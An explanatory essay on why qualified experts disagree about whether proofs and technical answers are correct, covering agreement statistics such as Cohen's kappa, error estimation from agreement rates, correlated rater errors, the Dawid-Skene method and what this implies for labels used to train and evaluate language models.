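# Why experts disagree about the accuracy of technical and mathematical content, and what this means for labels used to train and evaluate language models

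## What raters judge and how their agreement is measured

Experts qualified to check a proof, a scientific answer or a piece of code sometimes disagree about whether it is correct. Teachers and journal editors have long dealt with this problem. These disagreements now also affect language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers use expert verdicts to train and evaluate the models.

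Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, had 13 judges mark more than 5,000 proofs that language models had written for competition problems. Every judge had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of national selection for it. The judges used the same written guidelines, had the official solution where one existed, and marked each proof correct or incorrect. About one proof in ten went to two judges, who gave opposite verdicts on 9.6 percent of these, or roughly fifty proofs. In each case, either a judge made a mistake or the two were answering slightly different questions.

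Disagreement was more common in First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems from their own research and keep the solutions private until the test is over. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) reports that two or three mathematicians refereed each of 39 proofs for the second batch of problems. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test set drawn from their reports. Its builders dropped the proofs of one error-prone system, which left 29 or 30, and then kept only the 16 on which the referees agreed. The referees had therefore disagreed on nearly half of those 29 or 30 proofs.

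### Three judging tasks

A rater is a person who judges an item, and a label is the recorded judgement. The meaning of a label depends on what the rater had to do.

Checking a final answer is the least demanding task for a rater. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of research-level problems, includes a question about counting a certain family of graphs. One follow-up is to find the count for a particular case, which is 114. A program compares the model's number with this reference answer, which the benchmark treats as correct. When several mathematicians graded the same model answers, pairs of them agreed 93.7 percent of the time on whether the end result was right. An expert had to derive the 114 beforehand, and if that expert made a mistake, the program will mark correct answers wrong without anyone disagreeing.

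Judging a whole argument is harder. The rater has to follow each step, decide whether a cited theorem exists and applies, and decide whether a missing detail is harmless. The same pairs of mathematicians agreed only 66.7 percent of the time on whether an answer contained faulty logic. Checking only the final answer is not enough, because a model can reach a correct answer without a valid proof. Dekoninck and colleagues compared three models with similar final-answer scores on a set of competition problems. When a valid proof was also required, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 8 percent and that of OpenAI's o3 fell by almost 30 percent.

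The scale that raters use affects how often they disagree. The judges of the *Open Proof Corpus* chose between two verdicts, though they could abstain or flag a verdict as uncertain. *IMProofBench* grades run from 0 for no progress to 3 for a complete solution. The instructions to expert evaluators in *RMA* (2026) add an "inconclusive" label for an argument with a gap that might be repairable. On a two-way scale, a grader has to either accept or reject such an argument, and two graders with the same doubts can reach opposite verdicts.

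A rater produces a preference label by choosing the better of two answers. The judgement is relative, so the label looks the same whether the rater compared two sound proofs or two broken ones. Raters can also interpret "better" differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* that "helpful", a common criterion in such comparisons, may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another.

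### How labels reach a language model

In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers. Developers fit a reward model, a separate model that scores answers, to these preferences, typically with the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the gap between two scores into the probability of a preference. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Correctness labels can also be used directly in training. Dekoninck and colleagues trained a small model to judge proofs by rewarding it whenever it matched the human verdict, and its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 70.7 to 83.8 percent. They measured that accuracy on 292 other proofs labeled by the same pool of judges. Any blind spot the judges shared would therefore have affected the training, and the model would have been marked correct for reproducing it in the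 test. Developers also rely on human labels, whether reference answers, grades or preferences, to compare finished models.

### Reliability and validity

Statisticians distinguish between the reliability and the validity of a label. Labels are reliable if raters who judge the same item under the same conditions give it the same label. A label is valid if it is true, or more generally if it measures what it is meant to measure, and establishing this takes evidence from outside the ratings. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, note that validity is often hard to assess in their field because no reference standard exists for the quality of an image. Researchers there measure reliability instead, which they can compute from the scores alone.

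A single rater can score the same response inconsistently. Ghafouri and colleagues found one who gave the same reply to the message "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 points on three occasions. They also describe raters who are consistent but misread the criterion. A rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give very steady scores, and repeating the questions will never reveal that the scores measure something other than what the developers intended. In mathematics, two graders who believe the same false lemma will both accept a flawed proof that relies on it, every time they grade it.

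Agreement between judges measures the reliability of their labels, which is easily mistaken for validity. Dekoninck and colleagues report the accuracy of several models as proof judges, including 89.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5, alongside a human baseline of 90.4 percent. That baseline is the rate at which two human judges agreed. It is a fair comparison with the models as a measure of how often a second judge reproduces the first one's label, but estimating the share of labels that are true requires a further assumption about how judges err. The 16 First Proof solutions raise a similar difficulty. Keeping only the proofs on which referees agreed makes the labels more dependable, but it excludes the contested cases and would keep any mistake that every referee made.

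### Agreement rate and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of reliability is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Its weakness is that raters can agree by chance. Two graders who each passed nine in ten proofs at random, without reading them, would still agree most of the time.

Jacob Cohen, a psychologist, proposed a correction in 1960. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement to expect from two raters who keep their own overall proportions of each label but assign the labels independently:

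kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and negative values mean less than chance.

Suppose two graders mark two batches of 100 proofs. In each batch they disagree on 10 proofs, and each grader is the stricter one on five of those. In the first batch, both accept 85 proofs and both reject 5, so each grader accepts 90 and rejects 10. By chance they would both accept with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both reject with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the expected agreement is 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. In the second batch, both accept 45 and both reject 45, so each grader accepts 50 and rejects 50. The expected agreement is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

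| | Mostly accepted | Evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 85 | 45 |
| Both reject | 5 | 45 |
| Disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 90% |
| Expected agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

The difference comes from the rejections. In the first batch, when one grader rejects a proof, the other also rejects it in only 5 of 10 cases. In the second batch, the other grader also rejects it in 45 of 50 cases. The second pair is therefore more trustworthy for catching bad proofs, even though both pairs have the same agreement rate. In the full *Open Proof Corpus*, 43 percent of the proofs were correct. If the judges accepted about that share of the proofs they graded twice, their 90.4 percent agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.80.

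When one label is much more common than the others, kappa can be close to zero even if raters agree on nearly everything. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case in which one rater answered yes for all 100 items and the other for 98, giving 98 percent agreement and a kappa of exactly 0. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) asked three evaluators to classify 57 clinical trials. The evaluators agreed 84 percent of the time on whether each trial had randomised individuals or communities, with a kappa of 0.04.

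A kappa near zero is a poor summary of how often the raters agreed, but it does mean there is little evidence that they can recognise the rare category. Zec and colleagues therefore go a little far in treating such values as misleading and recommending a different coefficient throughout. If a study prints the table of counts, readers can see both facts and compute whichever coefficient they prefer.

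### Other coefficients, and the words attached to them

Weighted kappa suits ordered grades, because it penalises a gap of three points more than a gap of one. Exact and near agreement differ widely on the four-point scale of *IMProofBench*, where graders gave the same grade in 56.2 percent of comparisons and came within one point in 89.6 percent. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of raters, any type of scale and missing labels. With two raters and two unordered labels it behaves much like kappa, and on the worked batches it comes to about 0.45 and 0.80.

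Gwet's coefficient has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently, so lopsided labels do not lower it. Its basic version, AC1, is 0.88 for the first batch and 0.80 for the second, which reverses kappa's ranking of the two pairs of graders. A weighted version, AC2, covers ordered grades. *TAOBENCH* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used it for three judges who checked whether pairs of formal mathematical statements were equivalent, and reported 0.89 on 30 shared items. Most statements in the full set received one of the top two grades out of four, so kappa might well have been lower on the same labels.

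Researchers often describe these numbers in words. *GTBench* (2026), for example, calls kappas of 0.57 and 0.52 between two experts who graded answers in graph theory "moderate". Such labels go back to a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, with cut-off points based only on their own opinion. Later users have changed the scale. The *GTBench* version labels everything below 0.40 "fair" and the top band "excellent", while the original has weaker grades below "fair" and labels the top band "almost perfect".

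The choice of coefficient can also change the word used to describe the level of agreement. Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, computed both coefficients for a pair of clinicians diagnosing a personality disorder. Kappa was 0.565, which is "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale, and AC1 was 0.757, which is "substantial". Geijer and colleagues consider it a mistake to apply that scale to AC1, and they advise that kappas be compared between studies only in broad terms.

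One reason for their caution is that kappa depends on the number of categories. Two raters who are each right 85 percent of the time and err independently reach a kappa of 0.49 with two equally common categories and 0.69 with ten. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), a study of how people and language models diagnose students' mistakes in mathematics, sensibly fixes 0.70 in advance as a point of comparison and states that this is not a universal threshold for validity.

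### Five causes

Agreement coefficients do not show why two graders gave the same proof opposite verdicts. The graders may have applied different thresholds, meaning that they saw the same flaw but disagreed about whether it made the argument wrong. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) gives an example from student work, where the marking scheme left graders to decide whether an error was "major" or "minor". A language model often found real mistakes in the students' proofs but marked them more harshly than the teaching assistants did.

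Graders can also disagree because one overlooked an error that the other found. In that study, graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed on 87 percent of their marks for solution quality, and where they differed, one had often missed a mistake. The coordinator of the *Open Proof Corpus* traced most of the conflicts there to the same cause, which rewriting the instructions could not fix.

A grader who lacks background knowledge can seem strict. Some of those who graded second in *IMProofBench* failed a solution because they did not know that a theorem it cited exists and applies.

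Shared errors, by contrast, raise the agreement rate, because experts who make the same mistake on the same item agree with each other. The mistake is then found only if someone who does not share it reviews the item.

Finally, a verdict may mix accuracy with other qualities, such as clarity or proper credit to earlier work. In First Proof's third batch, in October 2026, thirty experts scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the system ProofCouncil passed nine of the ten problems on correctness but earned full marks for exposition on only four. A rater asked only to pick the better of two such proofs would have had to weigh the mathematics against the writing, and the label would not have recorded how the rater weighed them.

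## What an agreement rate reveals about error

When two judges marked the same proof in the *Open Proof Corpus*, they gave the same verdict 90.4 percent of the time. Dekoninck and colleagues infer that a single judge errs on about 5 percent of proofs, assuming that judges err independently. If judges tend to miss the same errors, the error rate could be much higher with the same agreement rate.

### From agreement to error

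Suppose that every proof is either correct or incorrect, and that each of two raters gives the wrong verdict with probability e, independently of the other. With only two possible verdicts, the raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. The probability that both are right is (1 − e)², and the probability that both are wrong is e², so the agreement rate A is

A = (1 − e)² + e²

Multiplying out gives 2e² − 2e + 1 = A, a quadratic equation whose smaller solution is

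e = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2

For A = 0.904, 2A − 1 is 0.808, its square root is about 0.899, and e is about 0.051, or 5.1 percent. This is slightly more than half the disagreement rate, because nearly every error produces a disagreement when errors are rare and independent. Both judges would be wrong about only 0.26 percent of proofs, or about one in 400. The corpus has only about 500 doubly marked proofs, so the estimate could range from roughly 3.6 to 6.5 percent by chance alone.

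The equation has another solution, an error rate of 94.9 percent. When there are only two possible answers, two raters who are nearly always wrong agree as often as two who are nearly always right. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), mention the extreme case, in which two raters always give the wrong answer and therefore agree perfectly. The agreement rate fits both solutions equally well, so the reason for ruling out the higher one is the raters' background. Former Olympiad contestants are very unlikely to be wrong that often.

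### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that every item has a true verdict. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objects that this assumption is often wrong for language data, where annotators may differ because a question is subjective or has several plausible answers. Her objection has little force when the question is whether a theorem is true, but more when it is whether a proof with an omitted step is acceptable. If two raters disagree about such a proof only because their standards for acceptance differ, the formula still counts one of them as wrong.

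The formula also treats the two raters as equally good. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂, the relation becomes

2A − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

An agreement rate of 90.4 percent also fits a perfect judge paired with one who errs on 9.6 percent of proofs. Their average error rate is 4.8 percent, close to the 5.1 percent for two equally accurate judges who err independently, but anyone using the labels would want to know which judge graded which proof.

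Finally, the formula treats false acceptances and false rejections as equally likely. This assumption has little effect on the estimated overall error rate, but it greatly affects the estimated share of accepted proofs that are wrong. Suppose that the doubly marked proofs resembled the rest of the corpus, so that judges accepted 43 percent of them. With equal rates of false acceptance and false rejection, about one accepted proof in fifteen would be wrong. If all the mistakes were false acceptances, the overall error rate would still be only 5.2 percent, but about one accepted proof in eight would be wrong. If all the mistakes were false rejections, every accepted proof would be correct. The agreement rate is the same in all three cases, but a developer who rewards a model for accepted proofs would reward wrong ones at very different rates.

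### When raters miss the same errors

Violating the independence assumption distorts error estimates the most. Suppose 10 percent of items contain a trap, such as a false lemma that looks familiar. Each rater misses the trap with probability 0.8 and judges the other 90 percent of items perfectly.

On an item with a trap, two raters both miss it with probability 0.64 and both notice it with probability 0.04, so they agree 68 percent of the time. They always agree on the 90 percent of items without a trap, so their overall agreement rate is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.68 = 96.8 percent. From that rate, the formula gives an error rate of 1.6 percent. The true error rate is about five times as high, at 0.1 × 0.8 = 8 percent, because 10 percent of items have a trap and each rater misses it 80 percent of the time.

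A majority vote raises the error rate. At least two of three raters miss a trap with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 0.896, so the majority is wrong on about 9 percent of all items.

| | Independent errors | Trap in 10% of items |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| One rater wrong | 1.6% | 8.0% |
| Both raters wrong | 0.03% | 6.4% |
| Majority of three wrong | 0.08% | 9.0% |

Discarding the items that two raters disagree on helps only a little. It removes 3.2 percent of the items, and 6.6 percent of the remaining labels are wrong.

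The raters in this example never confer, and their verdicts on any particular trap are independent. Their errors are still correlated because some items are harder than others. This also happens in practice. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a corpus in which annotators marked names in a text. Several tended to overlook the same hard-to-identify names, and these shared omissions counted as agreement.

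Even if raters' errors are not independent, an agreement rate sets a minimum for the error rate. When two raters choose between two labels and disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half the disagreement rate. For the *Open Proof Corpus* the minimum is 4.8 percent. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, prove a related limit for any number of categories. They assume that when one rater is right about an item, another is no less likely than usual to be right about it. The rate at which both raters are right is then at least the product of their accuracies. Raters agree whenever both are right, so the accuracy of two equally accurate raters cannot exceed the square root of their agreement rate.

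In the trap example, the upper limit on accuracy is the square root of 0.968, or 98.4 percent, but the raters' true accuracy is 92 percent. Low agreement is therefore good evidence of error if a true verdict exists, but high agreement is good evidence of accuracy only if there is a separate reason to think that the raters do not share errors.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual argument for taking a majority vote goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785. It concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If voters err independently and each is right with the same probability, greater than one half, a larger odd-numbered group is more likely to reach a correct majority, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If three independent raters are each right 85 percent of the time, all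 three are right with probability 0.614 and exactly two with probability 0.325, so the majority is right 93.9 percent of the time. With five such raters, the majority is right 97.3 percent of the time.

Voters who never confer can still make correlated errors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, votes are usually correlated through common causes, such as shared evidence or methods that all the voters learned. Graders of a proof have often studied the same textbooks and been given the same official solution. If one grader judges a proof correctly, the proof is more likely to be easy, so the other graders are more likely to be right too.

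One response is to assume that voters' errors are independent only among cases of the same kind, such as proofs with the same trap. This is much more plausible, but the theorem then requires voters to be right more often than not on every kind of case, and they are usually wrong on proofs with a trap. The encyclopedia calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence. An analyst who groups cases finely enough to make errors independent will almost inevitably find some groups in which most voters are wrong.

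A revised theorem allows for misleading cases. As a group grows, its accuracy approaches the share of cases in which voters are more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the share in which they are equally likely to be right or wrong. In the trap example, a single rater is 92 percent accurate and a majority of three is 91 percent accurate. The limit is 90 percent, because a very large panel would judge every ordinary item correctly and every trap incorrectly. The revised theorem guarantees that accuracy improves with size only if voters are, for instance, 80 percent accurate on at least as many cases as they are 20 percent accurate. The trap example violates this condition because the raters are 20 percent accurate on a tenth of the items and 80 percent accurate on none.

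The encyclopedia includes the example of mathematicians voting on whether a conjecture is true. Logic determines the correct answer, but misleading evidence or an obscure argument can lead individuals, and groups of any size, to the wrong one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independence a real panel has, using nine language models from seven developers as the judges. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli scored them against the majority label of 100 people per pair. The errors of two models had an average correlation of 0.391, which Kohli converted into a number of effectively independent votes:

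number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

For nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise the figure above 2.6. In the trap example the correlation is 0.78, so three raters count as about 1.2 votes.

The majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0 percent of the pairs. Kohli simulated judges that had the same individual error patterns but voted independently, and their majority vote was right about 94 percent of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9 percent of pairs. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent voting would have produced less than one such pair.

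Some of this correlation probably comes from the reference labels. People often disagree about such sentence pairs, and where the majority label is doubtful, nine good judges will appear to err together. Kohli measured the correlation for these models on this task, so we can't apply it to mathematicians who check proofs. But the result makes it hard to assume that different judges make different mistakes without measuring whether they do.

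### Estimating each rater's errors without an answer key

A majority vote weights all raters equally, although some are more accurate than others. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the error rates of individual raters when nobody knows the true answers. They developed the method for patient records, in which doctors may record the same fact differently.

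A simplified case shows how this is possible. Suppose that three raters err independently, each with a single error rate, and that they agree on the following shares of items:

| Pair | Agreement rate | 2A − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben | 86% | 0.72 |
| Anna and Carla | 77% | 0.54 |
| Ben and Carla | 74% | 0.48 |

Each number in the last column is the product of two raters' values of 1 − 2e. If we multiply the two numbers that involve Anna and divide by the third, we get the square of her value: 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81. Her value is therefore 0.9, and her error rate is 5 percent. The same calculation gives 10 percent for Ben and 20 percent for Carla. With only two raters, we would have one equation and two unknowns, so we could not calculate each rater's error rate.

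The full Dawid-Skene model allows any number of categories and gives each rater a separate error rate for each of them. For proofs, the unknown quantities are the share of proofs that are correct and, for each rater, the probability of accepting a correct proof and the probability of accepting an incorrect one. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Give each proof a provisional probability of being correct, such as the share of its raters who accepted it.
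2. Use these probabilities to estimate the raters' error rates and the overall share of correct proofs. A proof with probability 0.9 counts as nine tenths of a correct proof and one tenth of an incorrect one.
3. Use the estimated rates and Bayes's rule to calculate a new probability for each proof.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This is an early use of the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which Dawid and Skene describe as "slow but sure". The result can overrule a majority. Passonneau and Carpenter give an example that carries over to proofs. Suppose that 20 percent of proofs are correct and that three raters have these rates:

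| | Accepts a correct proof | Accepts an incorrect proof | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 75% | 40% | Accept |
| Rater 2 | 65% | 30% | Accept |
| Rater 3 | 90% | 20% | Reject |

The joint probability that the proof is correct and receives these three ratings is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975. The joint probability that it is incorrect and receives them is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768. The proof therefore has only an 11 percent chance of being correct, even though two of the three raters accepted it, because rater 3 is more accurate than the other two and correct proofs are rare.

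The method also works with some kinds of bad raters. A rater who accepts 90 percent of proofs regardless of quality has no effect on the result, because the two probabilities in that rater's row are equal and cancel out. A rater with a strong but consistent bias can still provide useful information.

Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to a task in which online workers chose the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence, with up to 25 labels per sentence. For 42 of 45 words, the model assigned a probability above 0.99 to 80 percent of the labels it inferred, although trained annotators had agreed poorly on many of the same words. These probabilities depend on the assumption that workers err independently. A model that treats 25 labels as independent evidence will nearly always end up close to certainty. Passonneau and Carpenter left item difficulty out of their model and acknowledge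 that including it would have been more realistic.

The trap example shows how this omission can make raters who are too lenient appear slightly too strict. Suppose that 45 percent of proofs are correct, 45 percent are plainly broken and 10 percent are broken in a way that each of three raters misses with probability 0.8. The raters accept every correct proof and 14.5 percent of broken ones. The Dawid-Skene model estimates that 54 percent of proofs are correct, and that raters reject 2.5 percent of correct proofs and accept only 0.6 percent of broken ones.

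This wrong solution exactly reproduces the frequency of every voting pattern, so testing how well the model fits the votes could not reveal the problem. Every proof with two acceptances and one rejection contains the trap, yet the model gives each of these proofs a probability above 99 percent of being correct.

Adding more judges does not necessarily solve the problem. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) constructs cases in which every judge is better than chance but the judges sometimes shift together to the wrong answer. A method that assumes independence treats such a shift as overwhelming evidence, and its error rate stays above a fixed level however many judges vote. A method that correctly models how the votes depend on each other can bring the error rate close to zero. The paper also fits models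 of this dependence to the votes of six language models on three tasks and gets better results than the classical methods. Kohli tried Dawid-Skene and accuracy-weighted voting on correlated panels, and neither closed more than 11 percent of the gap to independent voting, even with access to the correct answers.

The method has two further weaknesses when applied to technical labels. First, swapping "correct" and "incorrect" throughout gives a solution that fits the votes equally well, the same ambiguity as in the quadratic equation. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) resolves this in the usual way, by choosing the solution that agrees better with the majority votes, which assumes that the majority is usually right. Second, the model sorts items into separate classes. *AGORA* (2026) points out that this is the wrong model when quality varies continuously, as it may for proofs that range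 from complete to nearly complete to hopeless.

### Is human agreement a ceiling for a model?

Researchers often treat the agreement rate between people as the highest score that a model can reach. Boguslav and Cohen, in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), quote six papers, some by leading researchers, that make this claim about language-processing systems. None of the papers cites a source for it. Boguslav and Cohen searched for one and asked a professional literature search service to do the same, but neither found one.

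A model that agrees with a human rater as often as two raters agree with each other can still improve. If two raters label items as correct or incorrect, and each is right 85 percent of the time with independent errors, they agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5 percent of items. A model that matches one of these raters 74.5 percent of the time is itself 85 percent accurate, provided its errors are also independent. A perfect model would match a single rater 85 percent of the time, because it would disagree only when the rater is wrong, and it would match the majority vote of three such raters 93.9 percent of the time.

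By the same reasoning, if the human judges erred independently, a perfect judge would have scored about 95 percent against the labels of the *Open Proof Corpus*, so a judge could have scored above the human baseline of 90.4 percent.

A more general argument does not require a true answer. Suppose a share q of a large pool of raters prefers the more popular of two labels for an item. A model that always gives the more popular label matches a randomly chosen rater with probability q. Two randomly chosen raters agree with probability q × q + (1 − q) × (1 − q), which is a weighted average of q and 1 − q and so cannot exceed q. The two probabilities are equal only if the raters are unanimous or evenly split. The human agreement rate is therefore the ceiling on a model's score only if every item is one of these two cases. Otherwise, the best possible model scores higher.

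*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the 71.4 percent agreement between pairs of its experts as a practical upper bound for models. But its labels are majority votes, so a model might be able to match them more often than that. With three votes per item, the highest possible match rate could be anywhere from 71.4 to about 92 percent, depending on how the disagreement is spread across the items.

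Boguslav and Cohen found 20 systems, described in six papers, that scored above the human agreement rate. Some of these results are weaker than they look because they compare a system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, with a chance-corrected kappa for the humans. Kappa can be much lower than F1 on the same labels.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided this problem by using the same measure for both. They simulated two annotators who labeled items with some randomness, trained a simple model on 1,000 of the labels and tested it on 100 new items. Over 100 repetitions, the average F1 was 0.58 between the two annotators and 0.67 between the model and the annotators. The model scored higher because it learned the tendency behind the labels without repeating the annotators' random errors.

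The result held when the simulated annotators had different thresholds, because the model's answers were a compromise, closer to each annotator's answers than the annotators' were to each other. Across 54 combinations of settings, the model's score exceeded the annotators' agreement in 46. It fell short only where Richie and colleagues withheld information that the annotators had used, and in most of those shortfalls they had also added randomness to the model's answers. They suggest that models in earlier decades often lacked such information, which would explain why human agreement seemed to be an upper limit on model scores. Their simulations also showed that models tend to score higher where annotators agree more, so low agreement predicts a low score without setting a limit on it.

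Shared errors have the opposite effect and can push agreement above the ceiling. In the trap example, two raters agree on 96.8 percent of items, but a perfect model matches one rater on only 92 percent and the majority of three on only 91 percent. A model that makes the shared error on every trap item is right on 90 percent of items, yet it matches one rater on 98 percent and the majority on 99 percent. Ranking the two models by these labels would put the worse one first. The same can happen on a final-answer benchmark such as FrontierMath, a private set of hard mathematics problems, because when a reference answer is wrong, a model loses the point unless it makes the same mistake.

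Xu and colleagues propose testing whether a model is more accurate than the average rater by comparing a minimum for the model's true accuracy with a maximum for the raters'. The minimum is the model's rate of agreement with the combined human labels, and the maximum is the square root of the raters' rate of agreement with each other. By this test, several models for classifying sentiment and sentence relations were very probably more accurate than human annotators. The minimum is valid only if, on items where the human label is wrong, the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. The model that falls for every trap violates this condition. It matches 99 percent of the combined labels, which exceeds the raters' maximum of 98.4 percent, so it would pass the test despite being less accurate than a single rater.

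## Different standards for what counts as a valid proof

The calculations so far assume that a proof is either correct or incorrect. That assumption is doubtful when graders disagree about how much a proof has to justify.

A student wants to show that the integral of 1/t from 1 to x is ln x. For any power k other than −1, the integral of t^k from 1 to x is (x^(k+1) − 1) / (k + 1). This formula gives 0/0 at k = −1, but it approaches ln x as k approaches −1, and the student takes this limit as the answer.

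The answer is right, but the student has assumed that the limit of the integrals equals the integral of the limit, which is not always true. For example, a function that equals n strictly between 0 and 1/n, and 0 everywhere else, has an integral of 1 for every n. As n grows, its value at any fixed point eventually becomes 0 and stays there, so the limit function is 0 everywhere and its integral is 0. For powers of t between 1 and x the assumption is correct, and a line or two would justify it. One grader may regard those missing lines as routine, while another thinks they were the main thing the student had to prove. Both graders have seen the gap, but they have different standards for how much a proof must spell out.

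### 109 verdicts on one calculus argument

In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether a purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid. The mathematicians disagreed substantially. Missing background knowledge is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since the material was far below the level of their own research.

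The researchers then gave the mathematicians who had accepted the argument a reason that others had raised for rejecting it, and most kept their verdict. This is the best evidence about the cause of the disagreement, because a rater who had simply overlooked an error should change the verdict on seeing it. Most of these mathematicians apparently either knew of the problem already or thought it too minor to matter, though a study of this kind cannot rule out that some were just reluctant to back down.

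Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. A panel's verdict can therefore depend on which field its members come from. Suppose that 60 percent of applied mathematicians and 30 percent of pure mathematicians would accept a certain proof. A majority of three randomly chosen applied mathematicians would accept it 65 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for three pure mathematicians. If the panels were large enough, the applied panel would almost certainly accept the proof and the pure panel would almost certainly reject it, so each would look very reliable on its own.

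Those who rejected the argument were also more confident than those who accepted it. This may be because a person who rejects a proof can point to a particular step, while a person who accepts it can only say they found no serious error. Weighting the votes by confidence would therefore favour the stricter standard, perhaps unintentionally.

Inglis and colleagues conclude that contemporary mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity. Evidence from one argument is enough to support that conclusion, but not to show how often the difference in standards affects a verdict.

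### Typical proofs and unusual ones

A later survey suggests that the effect is limited. In it, 94 mathematicians judged whether each of five arguments was a proof. They disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but agreed strongly that typical proofs using standard methods were valid. They also considered the two disputed arguments atypical, knew that many colleagues might judge them differently, and thought their own verdicts depended on the context. The calculus argument shows that mathematicians can disagree even on an elementary topic, but they seem to have a fair idea of where their standards differ.

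The dispute about computers goes back to 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used one to check an enormous number of cases in their proof that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. De Toffoli and Fontanari (2023), in *Recalcitrant Disagreement in Mathematics*, report that some mathematicians did not accept the proof because the computer's part was essential to it. Some hold that a single person with the right training should be able to grasp a proof. That rule would also exclude some proofs by large groups of people, such as the classification of finite simple groups.

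Someone can refuse to call an argument a proof without doubting its conclusion. The mathematician William Thurston, quoted in an essay in the magazine Inference, wrote in 1994 that the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof had little to do with whether the theorem was true or the proof correct, and that people wanted to understand why the theorem was true. A rater who also wanted that understanding might have answered "no" to "Is this a proof?" and "yes" to "Is this correct?"

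There is no agreed definition of proof. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) describe proposed definitions that range from strictly formal ones to ones that depend on context and the people involved. A strictly formal definition requires every line to be an axiom or to follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule, and hardly any published proofs meet this standard as written. Under a definition that depends on context and people, an argument can become a proof or stop being one even if its text stays the same.

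### What expertise adds

Mathematicians are much better than students at finding clear mistakes. Inglis and Alcock (2012) tracked the eye movements of undergraduates and academic mathematicians while they judged whether arguments were valid. *Mathematical Proofs 101* (van Bommel, 2018) summarises the results: every mathematician rejected the arguments with clear mistakes, while the undergraduates did so only about half the time, no better than chance. The undergraduates spent more of their time than the mathematicians looking at formulas, and less checking whether each step followed from the one before.

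The study also included arguments whose validity was debatable, and students and mathematicians did not differ significantly in their judgements of these. We should expect this if expertise mainly helps people find flaws rather than decide how serious they are. But the students may not have judged these arguments as well as the mathematicians did. A student may accept an argument without noticing a gap that a mathematician noticed and judged harmless, and their labels would be identical. A lack of statistical significance is also weak evidence that two groups are the same.

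A classroom study that van Bommel describes points to the same weakness in students. Zerr and Zerr (2011) examined 105 cases in which one student reviewed another's draft proof. The reviewers passed 38 percent of the 52 incorrect drafts, but they suggested changes that would have introduced an error for only two of the 53 correct drafts.

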